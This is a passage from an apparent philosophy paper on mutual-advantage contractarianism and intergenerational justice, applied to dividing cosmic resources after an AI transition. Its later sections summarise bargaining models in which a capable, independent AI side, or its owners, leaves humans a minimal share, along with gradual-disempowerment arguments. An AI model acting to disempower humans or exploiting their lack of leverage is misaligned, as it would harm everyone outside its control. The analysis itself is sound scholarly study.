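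A defender of Buchanan can reply that A should keep some guards on call. B would then have a reason to keep her side of the agreement, though the guards would use up some of the gains. And A needs B to keep complying only if the agreement requires her to go on doing something. Suppose the 100 units are star systems, and A takes 75 of them to a region that B can never reach. Her later resentment does him no harm. Gauthier's argument works best where the strong need lasting cooperation from the weak, and it is much less persuasive for a division that nobody can reverse.

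It is also unclear whether a contractarian may use the proviso at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a dilemma. If the theory restricts the starting point by a moral rule, the agreement no longer seems to be the source of morality. If it doesn't, the result may be what Rawls called a division "to each according to his threat advantage". Lehning notes in *Right Constraints* that rights are the basis for agreement in Gauthier's theory, whereas Buchanan's contract creates them. Gauthier's answer, which depends on the argument about the slaves, is that he doesn't have to assume the proviso because compliance gives self-interested people their own reason to accept it.

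Gauthier added that rational people should be narrowly compliant, meaning that they keep agreements only if the terms are close to fair. Someone who would keep any agreement that was better than nothing would invite exploitation. Jody Kraus and Jules Coleman found a problem in this account, and Koons (1994), in *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice*, proposes an amendment to repair it. But even a well-defined policy of refusing unfair terms can leave the person who refuses worse off. If B holds out for 40 units while A insists on 75, they reach no agreement, and A has 50 while B has nothing. Compared with the fair division, A loses 10 and B loses 40, so A can hold out longer.

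### Narveson's objection

Jan Narveson, a libertarian contractarian, argued that the right baseline is the absence of agreement, not the absence of interaction. When A decides whether to accept some rules, he wants to know what will happen without them. He and B will still live near each other and may well fight, so it seems irrelevant to his choice what he would have had if B had never existed.

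Narveson uses much the same starting point as Buchanan but hopes to reach something like Locke's rights by agreement. Nearly everyone is vulnerable to attack, so nearly everyone gains from a general ban on force. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contractarian arguments tend to lead to libertarianism when people agree mainly out of fear of one another, and to a more supportive state when they agree mainly for the benefits of cooperation.

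But A isn't vulnerable to B in the coercive version of the example. If they agreed only to ban force, and each then worked alone, A would fall from 50 units to 30, so he would refuse. A ban on force combined with cooperation on Gauthier's terms would raise him from 50 to 60, but he has no reason to settle for 60 if he can get 75. I think Narveson is right about which comparison a self-interested person would make, but conceding this makes the theory much less attractive as an account of justice.

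The no-interaction baseline raises a further problem for the cosmic endowment. No individual could build a starship alone, so every living person's baseline share would be close to zero, and these shares would be nearly equal. But a company with advanced AI might say that its machines could settle the galaxy even if everyone else disappeared tomorrow. Other people's work helped produce those machines, though, and without that work the company's baseline would also be close to zero. Gauthier's test therefore depends on what we hold fixed when we imagine the others absent. Narveson's test avoids this problem, but it favors whoever would win a race or a war.

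### Reasons to keep the agreement

Even a fair agreement can be worth breaking, as the Prisoner's Dilemma shows. Buchanan, like Hobbes, relied on enforcement to remove the temptation, whereas Gauthier relied on constrained maximisation.

A constrained maximiser does her part in a joint plan only if she expects the others to do theirs. She must also expect to do at least as well if everyone follows the plan as she would if everyone acted separately, and the outcome must be close to the one that minimax relative concession would select. If any of these conditions fails, she does whatever benefits her most, so she is neither an altruist nor someone who keeps every promise.

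People must be able to recognise the disposition in one another, but Gauthier did not assume that they do so perfectly. He supposed that they are translucent, meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing but still make mistakes. His heads-or-tails game shows how much this matters. (Two heads pay $2 each, two tails pay $1 each, and a lone tails wins $3 while the other player loses $3.)

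Suppose half the population are constrained maximisers, and two of them recognise each other 80% of the time. Suppose also that a straightforward maximiser who meets one of them fools her 10% of the time. All other meetings end with both players showing tails. A constrained maximiser then averages $1.20 a game and a straightforward maximiser averages $1.10. If the cheats succeed 20% of the time, the averages are $1.00 and $1.20, and constraint no longer pays. More generally, let p be the chance of mutual recognition, q the chance that a cheat succeeds, and r the fraction of people who are constrained maximisers. Constraint pays when:

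p/q > 2 + 4(1 − r)/r

When r is one half, recognition has to be more than 6 times as likely as successful cheating, and when r is one tenth, more than 38 times as likely. So a few trustworthy people among many cheats would do badly unless they could identify one another very reliably.

Many critics accept that it may be advantageous to *have* this disposition but deny that this makes it rational to *act* on it. Once the other player has committed to heads, showing tails still earns an extra dollar. Gauthier replied that if a disposition is rational to have, the choices it leads to are rational too. A critic can answer that a reputation for furious revenge might also be advantageous, but this wouldn't make it sensible to carry out the revenge.

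The more serious objection for a division of cosmic resources is that a party may stop needing the others. Suppose A and B agree that A gets 60 units and B gets 40, and A later acquires machines that let him produce 100 units alone. Because he would now do worse under the agreement than by acting separately, he can abandon B and still be a constrained maximiser. He might hesitate if other people whose help he needed were watching, but not if his machines had replaced them too.

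Etieyibo (2009), in *David Gauthier's Moral Contractarianism and the Problem of Secession*, examines a similar case, in which some people are no longer productive, and concludes that on Gauthier's account it is not rational for better-off people to go on cooperating with them. Etieyibo's remedy is to count the value that people place on acts themselves, as well as on outcomes. A better-off person might then stay because they care about standing by an old partner. But they might just as well value independence, and then leaving would be rational, so the remedy helps those who are no longer productive only if the better-off already have the right values.

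Gauthier's later theory of rational cooperators doesn't clearly protect B either. *Rational Deliberation*, a review of his selected writings in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, reports that on this theory rational people choose Pareto-optimal outcomes, in which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. But if A has his 100 units and B has the 10 that she can make alone, that outcome may be Pareto-optimal too. Maximin proportionate gain cannot improve her position, because no surplus remains to divide.

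### Adding someone not yet born

We can return to the original example, before A has his machines, and add C, who will be born in 200 years. Like the woman who will farm George and Selma's valley, C can neither add to the surplus nor reduce it by refusing to cooperate.

If a mediator nevertheless gave C a place in the bargain, with a baseline of zero and a full claim to the surplus, each party could gain up to 60 units. The rule would then give A 50, B 30 and C 20, with each conceding two thirds of that possible gain. But A and B could each get 10 more by leaving C out. Gauthier avoided this result by allowing parties to claim only the part of the surplus that they help to produce. C helps to produce none of it, so C's maximum claim equals C's baseline. C's relative concession is then undefined because its denominator is zero.

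C's baseline is also unclear. A no-interaction baseline requires us to imagine the world without A and B. If they are C's ancestors, C would never exist. If C existed anyway, C might find the whole endowment untouched, or might be unable to reach it because the technology came from earlier people. A no-agreement baseline depends on what would happen if A and B failed to agree. They might fight for decades and leave more than they would have by cooperating, or much less. A long conflict would also change which people met and had children, so somebody else would probably be born instead of C.

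We also can't settle C's baseline by choosing a convenient figure. If we set it at all 100 units, the three baselines add up to 140, and no division can satisfy everyone. If we set it at zero, a division can meet all three baselines, but only because we have assumed that A and B have nothing of C's to take. Whether they could still worsen C's position in the sense the proviso forbids depends partly on whether taking a resource permanently differs from merely using it.

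## Testing whether overlapping lives bring later generations in

C, born 200 years after A and B's bargain, got nothing from it because earlier people can benefit or harm later people, who cannot do either in return. Philosophers call this the non-reciprocity problem. Meyer (2008) observes in *Intergenerational Justice* that people who are never alive at the same time cannot cooperate or exchange anything, so considerations of justice may seem not to apply between them.

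Stephen Gardiner's "pure intergenerational problem" concerns generations that follow one another without overlapping. Each can use up a resource or hold back for the next. Every generation except the first would gain if they all held back, since each would inherit more. But *Why we need future generations* (Corvino, 2022) explains that each generation also has an incentive to free-ride on the one after it. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, both players could gain from an agreement, and if they met repeatedly they could punish each other for breaking it. Here the first generation has nothing to gain from any agreement, and nobody can punish people who have already died. In *A Contract on Future Generations?* (2009), Gardiner argues that this problem is more severe than the Prisoner's Dilemma, and that attempts by Gauthier and Rawls to connect the generations in a chain have so far been inadequate.

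But real generations overlap. A and B will grow old among people born after their agreement, and may need those people's help. If so, premise 3 is false for at least some later beings, and Gauthier thought the effect would spread to all of them.

### Gauthier's chain of generations

Gauthier points out in *Morals by Agreement* that generations "do not march on and off the stage of life in a body" (quoted in Arrhenius 1999, *Mutual Advantage Contractarianism and Future Generations*). Everyone deals with some older people and some younger ones. A woman settling terms with her elders has to remember that she will later need similar terms from her juniors, who will need them from their own juniors. Each generation must therefore offer the next one terms that the next can offer to its own successors.

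Arrhenius illustrates this with a family. Your future nephew will look after your daughter in her old age only if he has £10,000 in the bank. Your daughter knows this, so unless you set the money aside for him, she will save for her own old age instead of looking after you. If paying for your own care would cost more than £10,000, you do better to provide for the nephew, even if he is born after your death. But if it would cost only £8,000, you do better to pay for your own care, since you have reason to provide for the nephew only up to the value of your daughter's help.

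In 1995 Kevin Sauvé objected that constrained maximisation, Gauthier's remedy for the Prisoner's Dilemma, does not work across generations. He argued that if each generation will save for the next only when earlier generations have saved, none will ever start. Joseph Heath replied in *Intergenerational Cooperation and Distributive Justice* (1997) with a game in which the players' lives overlap.

### Heath's repeated game

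Arrhenius gives a simpler version of the game. Four people are alive at any time, and each lives for four periods of twenty years. Someone is born at the start of each period, and the oldest person dies at the end. They share a corn field, and in each period every person chooses whether to cooperate in working it. If x people cooperate, each of them gets 2x units and anyone who defects gets 2x + 3, so everyone gets 3 if nobody cooperates.

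Within a single period, defecting always yields one unit more than cooperating. If k other people cooperate, cooperating gives 2k + 2 units and defecting gives 2k + 3. If everyone defects for this reason, each person gets 3 units a period and 12 over a lifetime, whereas each would get 8 a period if all four cooperated.

Heath's remedy is a trigger strategy. Everyone cooperates until the last period of their life and then defects. If anyone defects earlier, everybody defects from then on. The oldest person can defect safely because she will be dead before anyone can respond. So in each period three people cooperate and get 6 units each, while the oldest gets 9. Over a lifetime each person gets 6 + 6 + 6 + 9, or 27.

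Suppose someone defects in the first period of her life. The oldest person is defecting too, so only two people cooperate, and she gets 7 units instead of 6. After that everyone defects and she gets 3 in each of her remaining periods, for a total of 16. Waiting doesn't help her. If she defects with three periods left, she gets 13 units from then on instead of 21, and with two periods left she gets 10 instead of 15. The others also have reason to carry out the punishment, since a person who cooperates alone gets 2 units instead of the 3 she would get by defecting.

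Here the young work alongside an old person who contributes nothing, and decades later other young people do the same for them. Game theorists call this indirect reciprocity, since cooperation does not depend on anyone repaying the person who helped them. It also answers Sauvé, because each person cooperates out of concern for what younger people will do later, whether or not earlier generations were generous.

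Arrhenius then adds a fertiliser. If the people in period 1 use it, each cooperator gets 3x units in that period instead of 2x. The yield then returns to normal, but from period 5 onwards the soil is dead. All four people who used the fertiliser will have died by then, so they seem to gain without losing anything.

Heath argued that they would not gain, and his reasoning runs backwards from the end. In period 5 there is no crop to share, so everyone defects whatever happened before. In period 4, therefore, nobody has any future cooperation to lose, and they all defect then too. That leaves nothing to lose in period 3, and the same reasoning applies to periods 2 and 1. Everyone gets 3 units a period, including the people who used the fertiliser. (On Arrhenius's figures period 1 is actually a tie, because tripling the yield cancels the extra unit from defecting. A slightly smaller boost would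 make defection strictly better there as well.)

Heath concluded that every generation holds an effective threat against all earlier ones. Later people never have to carry it out against anyone in particular, because earlier people who foresee that cooperation will end will stop cooperating themselves. He stressed that the argument relies only on self-interest and the expectation that later people will act rationally, not on any obligation to posterity. In his view, it therefore avoids Derek Parfit's non-identity problem. That problem arises because a policy may affect who is born, and people who owe their existence to it can hardly say that it left them worse off.

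Heath also suggested a real case of such unravelling. Many Canadian baby boomers had paid too little into the Canada Pension Plan and were in effect relying on younger people to make up the difference. The shortfall was so large that they began to expect younger people to refuse, which gave some boomers a reason to want to leave the plan.

### Depletion that later people will accept

The fertiliser in Heath's argument ends cooperation for good. Arrhenius shows that the threat fails against less drastic policies.

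In his first example, the fertiliser makes the soil useless only in period 5. People born in periods 3 and 4 will live to see the field recover, so they still have something to lose by defecting. Cooperation survives if everyone follows a modified rule that also permits people to defect in the last period they can get any crop and whenever there is no crop. The table lists what the four people alive in each period receive, from oldest to youngest.

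| Period | Without the fertiliser | With the fertiliser |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9, 6, 6, 6 | 12, 9, 9, 9 |
| 2 | 9, 6, 6, 6 | 9, 6, 6, 6 |
| 3 | 9, 6, 6, 6 | 9, 6, 6, 6 |
| 4 | 9, 6, 6, 6 | 7, 7, 4, 4 |
| 5 | 9, 6, 6, 6 | 3, 3, 3, 3 |
| 6 | 9, 6, 6, 6 | 9, 6, 6, 6 |

A person born in period 4 gets 22 units over her lifetime by keeping to the rule and at most 14 by breaking it in that period. The corresponding figures for someone born in period 3 are 22 and 17. Both would have had 27 if nobody had used the fertiliser, but neither can do better by refusing to cooperate. All four people who used it end up ahead, including the youngest, who gains 3 units in period 1 and lives long enough to lose 2 in period 4. In total, the fertiliser adds 12 units to the harvest and destroys 20. The people in period 6 could then use it again.

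Arrhenius adds that cooperation can survive if the damage lasts up to g − 2 periods, where g is the number of generations alive at once. The limit is two periods with four generations, and six with the eight in Heath's model. If people live for 80 years, these limits are 40 and 60 years. Later people's protection therefore depends on how many periods the theorist divides a human life into, and Arrhenius asks how anyone could choose that number without being arbitrary.

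In the second example, the damage is permanent, but from period 5 onwards cooperation still pays slightly more than the 3 units people would get without it. Arrhenius says the difference can be as small as we like, but this requires the temptation to defect to shrink too, because losing a hundredth of a unit later would not deter someone who could gain a whole extra unit by defecting. The example still works if defectors continue to get 3 units more than cooperators. The payoff for cooperating can then fall from 2x to just over 0.9x before defecting becomes the better choice. At that point a lifetime of cooperation is worth about 13.8 units, compared with 27 from a healthy field and 12 without any cooperation. The first generation can therefore destroy nearly nine tenths of what later people would have gained from cooperating, and those later people will still cooperate.

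In the third example, earlier generations damage the field and also overfish the river and empty the forest of game, which lowers what later people can get on their own. Suppose that from period 5 onwards cooperation yields 1 unit and going without it yields nothing. Heath defined a depletionary policy as one that will foreseeably make cooperation worth less than the state of nature, so this policy does not count as depletionary, although everyone is then far worse off than before. Later people will cooperate because they would starve otherwise. This resembles A's threat to burn B's crop, except that the earlier generations do the damage without any negotiation.

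A division of the cosmic endowment could easily have the features of the second and third examples. Suppose the living took every star but one and left later beings enough energy to live on if they worked together. Later beings would then have good reason to cooperate with one another, so the living would not need to fear a collapse.

### Whether the threat is believable

Arrhenius also doubts the backward reasoning itself, which game theorists call backward induction. It requires people to be extremely rational, to believe that everyone else is too, and to keep believing this over several generations. It also leads to strange conclusions in other cases. Suppose a professor announces an exam for some day next week and says that on the morning of the exam her students will have no good reason to expect it that day. The students reason that it can't be on Friday, because if it hadn't happened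 by Thursday, they would expect it on Friday morning. With Friday excluded, it can't be on Thursday either, and so on until they conclude that there can't be an exam. Then the professor gives one, and they are surprised. Arrhenius suggests that Heath's result may be another paradox of this kind, and so a reason to distrust the method.

Such doubts do not help later generations. If people don't reason all the way back from period 5, they may go on cooperating in a field they know will die, and those who used the fertiliser will keep their gains.

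Heath accepted that his argument did not rule out every wasteful or unequal arrangement. He proposed that the generations choose among the stable arrangements through an imaginary bargain, which would divide the surplus roughly equally between earlier and later people. Later generations could then treat an unfair policy as a reason to stop cooperating, as Gauthier's narrowly compliant people do. Heath thought the theorist was free to add this condition because rational choice theory does not specify what should count as acceptable.

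Arrhenius finds this odd. In his first two examples, later people would lose by refusing to cooperate, so earlier people have no reason to expect them to refuse. He also asks why, if the argument rests entirely on the imaginary bargain, it doesn't appeal to that bargain directly. A mutual-advantage theory requires the added condition to come from self-interest, and it does not.

Heath's position is a little stronger than this suggests. If everyone expected everyone else to stop cooperating after an unfair policy, each person would do best by stopping too, since cooperating alone would leave them worse off than defecting. No one would then need to enforce the threat. But later people would all gain by agreeing to ignore the old offence. They could easily discuss this with one another, and the people they were supposed to punish would already be dead. An early generation that foresaw such an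 agreement would have little reason to fear the threat.

### Pensions and the need for younger workers

Heath developed the idea further in *The Structure of Intergenerational Cooperation* (2013), using pay-as-you-go pensions, in which today's workers pay today's pensioners. In Corvino's summary, workers support the retired because they expect the next generation to support them. If one generation stopped paying, the next would have no reason to support people who had cheated, and might begin to doubt its own successors. The mistrust could spread until everyone was worse off.

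Heath (2025), in *Intergenerational and intragenerational cooperation*, explains why private savings don't free the old from dependence on the young. Few people can store thirty years of food. Retired people with money in the bank instead hold a claim on goods that younger people will produce, and the young can refuse to honour it, for example by letting inflation destroy its value. Barr (2021), in *Pension design and the failed economics of squirrels*, likewise starts from the point that younger workers produce most of what pensioners consume. Heath estimates that people in rich countries give up only about 20% of their earnings while they work and then live in relative comfort for another 18 years on average. They therefore have a good deal to lose if the young stop cooperating.

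So premise 3 is false for people who are born in time to support those now living. But the size of each generation matters. In *The Practice Independence of Intergenerational justice*, Corvino follows Reglitz in imagining a shrinking population. A middle generation might stop paying its many elders and provide for itself, because it can see that the next generation will be too small to support it. In *Intergenerational Cooperation and Justice between Age Groups*, Bognár (2024) also uses a simple model of indirect reciprocity to show how cooperation can break down, and relates it to real demographic trends.

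Corvino raises a more basic difficulty about the direction in which benefits and burdens pass between generations. Pensions flow upwards, from young to old, so the young can withhold them, but climate damage and public debt flow downwards. To enforce a chain of duties that runs downwards, the older generation has to keep some hold over the one in the middle. A grandmother can protect her granddaughter by threatening to disinherit her daughter for squandering the family's money, but she loses this power once she hands the money over or dies. Permanent ownership of a galaxy also passes downwards, and the living would not have to earn it from any older generation that wanted them to save some for their successors.

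### Corvino's direct reciprocity

Corvino tries to do without the chain. He argues that future people benefit us now because we expect them to exist. Companies invest in research partly because they expect customers who have not yet been born. Governments borrow expecting future taxpayers to repay. The Channel Tunnel cost £9.5 billion, 80% of it borrowed, and employed more than 15,000 workers. The company that financed it was founded in 1986 and paid its first dividend only in 2009. In Corvino's view, those workers got their wages partly thanks to passengers who did not exist yet.

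He extends the argument to people we will never meet. Suppose astronomers discover that the sun will explode in 2100. By 2070, people in middle age would find it hard to borrow and have little reason to repay old debts. An investor buying a bond in 2040 would foresee this and might spend her money instead. People in this century would therefore be worse off if no one lived in the next.

Corvino derives from this a principle of "transgenerational sufficiency", under which the living should leave future people well enough off that we can reasonably expect them to continue the projects we have begun. He says it is a principle of justice only while the benefits to the living exceed the burdens.

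The philosopher Samuel Scheffler had already argued that we depend on future people, though more for the meaning of our activities than for income. If everyone became infertile, he thought, cancer research would seem pointless, and even games and music would give less pleasure. Corvino accepts part of this, but he imagines a researcher who alone knows that humanity will soon be infertile. He thinks she might well continue, since she would still have her salary, her status and the enjoyment of hard problems. She would stop once the news became public and her funding disappeared.

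Corvino's examples show that we would be poorer if we expected no successors, but not that our successors can bargain. He concedes that unborn people cannot refuse any offer the living make them. If the offer is too low, they will be less able to continue our projects, and we lose whatever we would have gained from that. A farmer who starves his hens also gets fewer eggs, but he does not need their agreement. Wiseman (2025), in *On synchronic direct intergenerational reciprocity*, rejects Corvino's proposal on both of the main views of justice as reciprocity, which are based on self-interest and on fairness. He argues that neither view would treat the relation Corvino describes as the right kind, or endorse transgenerational sufficiency in a contract between generations, and that any theory of the same type has these problems.

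Even if the proposal succeeded, it would secure very little of the cosmic endowment for later beings. The owner of a galaxy might want tenants who could pay rent and customers who could buy energy. That would give him a reason to leave them solvent, but they could be solvent without owning any stars. If he wanted the galaxy for his own projects and had machines to carry them out, he might not need tenants at all.

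### Reciprocity without exchange

Other recent work also appeals to reciprocity but changes what it requires. In *Justice Across Generations*, Gentile and Sacconi (2026) introduce a collection of papers on Rawls's idea of reciprocity, which he placed between impartiality and mutual advantage. They distinguish comparative reciprocity, which concerns actual exchange and how its benefits are distributed, from noncomparative reciprocity, which concerns institutions through which citizens treat one another as free and equal.

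Gentile and Sacconi use this distinction to classify Christie Hartley's argument about generations that never overlap. Hartley argues that present citizens owe one another respect as participants in a democratic project they expect future people to inherit, and that staying faithful to that project requires them to consider how their actions will affect the people who continue it. Tiziana Andina, another contributor, treats reciprocity as exchange among contemporaries and therefore thinks that duties to distant generations need a different foundation. Gentile and Sacconi do not set out to defend or abandon reciprocity.

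Hartley's argument may persuade someone who already accepts a duty of mutual respect, but a self-interested bargainer can ask what he would lose by ignoring it. The same problem arises for Rawls's later proposal that each generation should follow the savings principle it would have wanted earlier generations to follow. The philosopher David Heyd points out that if one generation fails to comply, its successors can do nothing to correct the injustice.

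### When the old no longer need the young

Neither Arrhenius's paper nor Heath's 2025 article discusses automation, so its effect on the chain of generations is an inference from their arguments. In the corn-field game, the young can deter the old because a lifetime without cooperation yields 12 units instead of 27. Suppose machines let each owner produce 7 units a period without help. An owner working alone would then get 28 units over a lifetime, more than the 27 from cooperation, so the young could no longer deter her by refusing to cooperate.

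Support from younger to older people would weaken as well. In Heath's account, a 40-year-old worker supports today's pensioners because she will need younger workers when she is old. If she expects machines to look after her instead, she has no self-interested reason to keep supporting them. People who grew old just before the machines arrived could lose that support even though they still needed it.

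Younger people might keep other kinds of leverage for a time. They could vote to tax the owners, let inflation wipe out their savings or refuse to enforce their titles. Whether these threats would work depends on who still needs whom after the AI transition, and that question also applies to people who are already adults.

A one-time division of the cosmic endowment would remove the threat in another way. The corn field needs work in every period, so each new generation has labor it can withhold. The generations in Heath's model never renegotiate, because the arrangement already determines what it is rational for each to do, but the arrangement lasts only while each does better by keeping to it. Owners who had already taken permanent control of their galaxies, and whose machines could run and defend them, would not need later generations to keep to the agreement.

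Some owners might still want human company or care in old age and offer part of their holdings in return. Later people could acquire stars that way and pass some on to people younger than themselves for similar services. But as the family with £10,000 at stake shows, an owner would pay no more than the help was worth to her, and no more than the cost of machine help she liked as much. Someone who owned a galaxy might therefore give up only a very small part of it.

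If people lived much longer, more generations would overlap, but the young might not keep the leverage that overlap gives them today. An owner who lived for ten thousand years would meet people from hundreds of later generations. If she stayed healthy and her machines met her needs, none of them would have anything to withhold from her. The same would be true if the owner were a digital mind that did not age. The chain Gauthier described depends on people growing old and needing help, as well as on their lives overlapping.

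## Working out which living people have bargaining power

Someone whose machines meet all her needs may have no self-interested reason to bargain with her living neighbours either. Most people alive at the AI transition will probably not control advanced AI. Machines may do the work they used to sell and guard the property they might have threatened. If claims of justice require bargaining power, the argument that excludes later beings could also exclude most living people and leave the cosmic endowment to whoever controls the machines.

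### A model of unequal bargaining

Some people hope that humans will do well alongside advanced AI because each will need the other. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) uses bargaining theory to test this hope, with a model in which humans and AI divide one unit of resources. ("Mutualism" is the biologists' word for a relationship that benefits both partners.) Mohseni points out that the model also covers AI that remains a tool with no goals of its own, but the second party is then whoever controls the AI. The other party is everyone else.

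Everyone else gets a share x of the resources, and their payoff is:

payoff = 1 − e^(−sx)

Here s measures how productive resources are in their hands. Each extra unit helps them less than the one before, so the formula suits people with modest wants. Before AI, they hold all the resources (x = 1) and s is 1, which gives a payoff of about 0.63. AI raises s, so they can reach the same payoff with a share of only 1/s. If s is 10, a tenth of the resources makes them as well off as they were before.

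The AI side's output depends on its capability, the resources it keeps, and whether everyone else gets enough to maintain the labour, institutions and infrastructure that the machines rely on. If they get less than that, the AI side's output falls to a fraction θ of what its resources could otherwise produce. Mohseni calls θ the AI's independence from humans. It ranges from 0, where the AI side then produces nothing, to 1, where it loses no output.

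Mohseni judges the result against a no-interaction baseline, which for everyone else is the 0.63 they had before AI. But the bargaining starts from the disagreement point, which is what each side gets if bargaining fails. At that point everyone else loses a fraction δ of their 0.63, which is their cost of conflict. The loss doesn't require a war, since they also become poorer if the AI side outbids them for land, energy and materials. They can therefore accept a peaceful and efficient deal and still be worse off than if AI had never existed.

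### What a dominant side has to offer

Suppose s is 10 and conflict would cost everyone else half their payoff. They need 10% of the resources to match their old position, but their disagreement payoff is only about 0.32, which a 3.8% share is enough to provide.

Suppose also (these two figures are invented) that θ is 0.8 and that a 2% share is enough to maintain what the machines rely on. The AI side can produce 80% of its maximum without an agreement, so it gains from any agreement that leaves it with more than 80% of the resources. If everyone else got between 10% and 20%, both sides would be better off than they would be without each other. Whether they settle in that range depends on bargaining power, which in this model covers advantages such as patience and speed. Mohseni uses Nash's solution with a weight for each side's power, and it gives these results:

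| AI side's share of the bargaining power | Share for everyone else |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10.5% |
| 90% | 5.3% |
| Close to 100% | 3.8% |

With equal power, everyone else ends up slightly better off than before AI. A dominant AI side offers them just under 4%, and they gain nothing by refusing, even though this halves their earlier payoff. If conflict would not harm them, even a dominant AI side would have to offer 10%. The AI side keeps the difference because it can threaten to harm them, just as A gained by being able to burn B's crop.

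An AI side that cares only about its own output will give up at most the fraction of that output that cooperation adds, which is 1 − θ. When s is 10, both sides can therefore do better than their no-interaction baselines only if θ is below 0.9. Capability doesn't change this limit, because a more capable AI side produces proportionately more both with and without other people's help.

The economics writer Noah Smith has argued that most people may keep well-paid jobs even if AI is better at everything, since the amount of AI is limited. Mohseni replies that being useful is not enough. If people add 5% to the AI side's output but need 10% of the resources to live as well as before, they may all have jobs and still be worse off. Rival AI companies could bid against one another for people's help, but only up to the 5% it adds. Americans kept horses and mules while they needed them, but the number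 of animals fell by more than half after tractors and motor vehicles took over the work.

When θ reaches 1, there is nothing left to trade. The AI side loses by giving away any unit, so it makes no agreement and everyone else gets their disagreement payoff. Their only remaining leverage is the ability to do damage. In this example, they would have to be able to destroy more than a tenth of what the AI side could produce with all the resources. A fixed capacity for damage will not be enough for long, because if it could destroy 20% of the AI side's output today, it could destroy only 2% once that output has grown tenfold.

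Mohseni assumes that AI systems become more independent and harder to hurt as they become more capable. If new tasks that only humans can do keep appearing, θ may never get close to 1.

### Depending on the stronger side's care

An AI side that neither needs other people nor fears them may still care about them. In the model, it gives their payoff a weight α and its own output a weight of 1 − α. When the AI side is an AI system, α measures its alignment with humans. When it is a group of owners, α measures their concern for everyone else. If θ is 1 and the AI side has nearly all the bargaining power, everyone else stays above their old position only if:

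α > κ / (κ + s/e)

Here κ is the AI side's output per unit of resources, and e is about 2.72. If s is 10, the threshold is 0.73 when κ is 10, 0.96 when κ is 100, and over 0.99 when κ is 1,000. The exact figures depend on the units of measurement, but the threshold rises with κ because a more capable AI side gives up more output with each unit of resources it leaves to others.

That result holds only if the AI side has a use for everything it can get and κ grows faster than s. If κ and s rose together from 10, the threshold would stay at 0.73, because people would need less and less as the AI side's output grew.

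In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (artificial general intelligence, or AI able to do most of what people can), Bostrom (2025) describes a case in which even slight generosity would be enough. An owner of 1,000 galaxies who gave away 0.1% of them could provide every living person with ten solar systems. Bostrom doesn't rely on such generosity. He notes that philanthropists may behave differently after such a large change, and that some people want more than their rivals have, which no amount of resources can give everyone. The ten solar systems would also be a free gift in Hobbes's sense, so nobody could demand them.

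Owners of advanced AI might also take every star except the Sun and leave the Earth alone. Mohseni accepts that people lose nothing if the AI side can get what it wants without taking what they have. People would then be as well off as before AI, but would own none of the cosmic endowment. Leaving people no worse off than before is thus a very low standard for dividing the galaxies, and Mohseni does not claim that it is a standard of fairness.

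### Controlling what the machines need

A group can be indispensable even if no single member is. Mohseni shows that if several groups of people can all supply the same input, they bid one another down until each gets only its disagreement payoff, however much the AI side needs the input. For example, a power grid may depend on a pool of a million technicians, but if its owner needs only a thousand of them, the owner can hire those who accept the lowest pay. The technicians get more only if they act together, through a union or a state, or if they control something the owner cannot get elsewhere.

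Mohseni also computes an example in which 5% of the population controls what the AI depends on, such as computing hardware and its supply chain. This elite stays above its old position without any care from the AI side until θ reaches 0.92, while the rest of the population already needs an α of 0.81 when θ is 0.5. The gap arises because Mohseni assumes that the rest have less bargaining power than the elite and lose four times as much from conflict. With the elite's figures, the rest would need no care when θ is 0.5, so organising could help them a great deal while the AI side still depends on people.

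Under mutual-advantage contractarianism, the parties with bargaining power include AI developers, chip makers, nuclear-armed states, and groups of workers who can stop production together. A retired teacher with no savings has bargaining power only as part of a larger group that others have reason to fear or need, such as an electorate.

### Institutions that no longer need people

Electorates may lose their leverage too. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies and states have served people reasonably well because they needed people to function. Workers receive about 60% of US national income, and their wages largely fund consumer spending, which makes up about 70% of the economy. If AI replaced human labour, people would lose their wages and much of their influence over what companies produce. Strikes would achieve nothing, because companies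 would already have replaced their workers.

Governments depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues cite historical research that links this dependence to public education and wider political rights, since states competing with one another need skilled workers and motivated armies. Even a dictator needs guards, who can refuse to shoot. A government that taxed AI companies and used autonomous weapons would have much less to fear from its citizens. The closest existing parallel is the rentier state, which is funded by oil or similar revenue, needs few taxes from ordinary people, and can use its wealth to keep the army and the elite loyal.

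Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, apply the same comparison to companies as well as governments. They argue that AGI would remove powerful actors' incentive to invest in ordinary people, just as resource wealth has led some states to neglect their citizens.

Trammell and Ho (2026) suggest in *Controlling the capital after AGI* that this view may be too fatalistic. Nearly every rich country makes large payments to people whose labour has little market value, including many elderly or disabled people. Taxpayers support a legal system that punishes anyone who stops contributing, and each has reason to comply while the others do, so such an arrangement could last indefinitely.

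But the countries that make these payments still depend on the labour of most of their citizens, who vote, have elderly parents and expect to grow old themselves. It is much less clear that the payments would survive if almost nobody's labour was valuable. Trammell and Ho describe an extreme version in which robot owners cooperate only with other owners who make a yearly transfer to the rest of the population. They know of nobody who proposes relying on this arrangement, because a shock or a renegotiation among the owners could end it.

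### Agreeing before anyone has won

The case for including more people is stronger if the bargain takes place early. Suppose two contenders each have an even chance of winning everything. For someone whose payoff follows Mohseni's formula with s = 10, that gamble is worth about 0.50, while a guaranteed half of the resources is worth about 0.99, so she would agree to share. She doesn't need Rawls's veil of ignorance to reach this conclusion, because she actually doesn't know who will win.

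Someone who values every unit equally would value a guaranteed half and a 50% chance of everything at 0.50 each, so she gains by agreeing only if the agreement prevents a wasteful or dangerous race. Contenders like her are also likely to want shares that match their odds of winning. If one of them has a 90% chance, she has no reason to settle for half unless the race would cause a lot of destruction.

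*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) shows that avoiding a dangerous race can be worth a lot, even to the leader. In its model, firms can develop AI faster by cutting safety, and a disaster destroys the prize. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2, on a scale where full safety would slow a firm by 1, and each firm regards a rival's victory as 80% as bad as a disaster. The leader then has to cut safety so far that the chance of avoiding disaster is only 25%. If the prize is worth 1, the leader can expect 0.25 and the rival 0.05.

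Now suppose both firms have pledged that the winner will give half the prize to good causes, and that each firm thinks money spent this way is worth 80% as much as money it keeps. Winning matters less, so the leader can be more careful about safety, and the chance of avoiding disaster rises to 45%. The leader's expected payoff rises to about 0.41 and the rival's to about 0.23. So even a firm that already knows it will win can gain by making the pledge.

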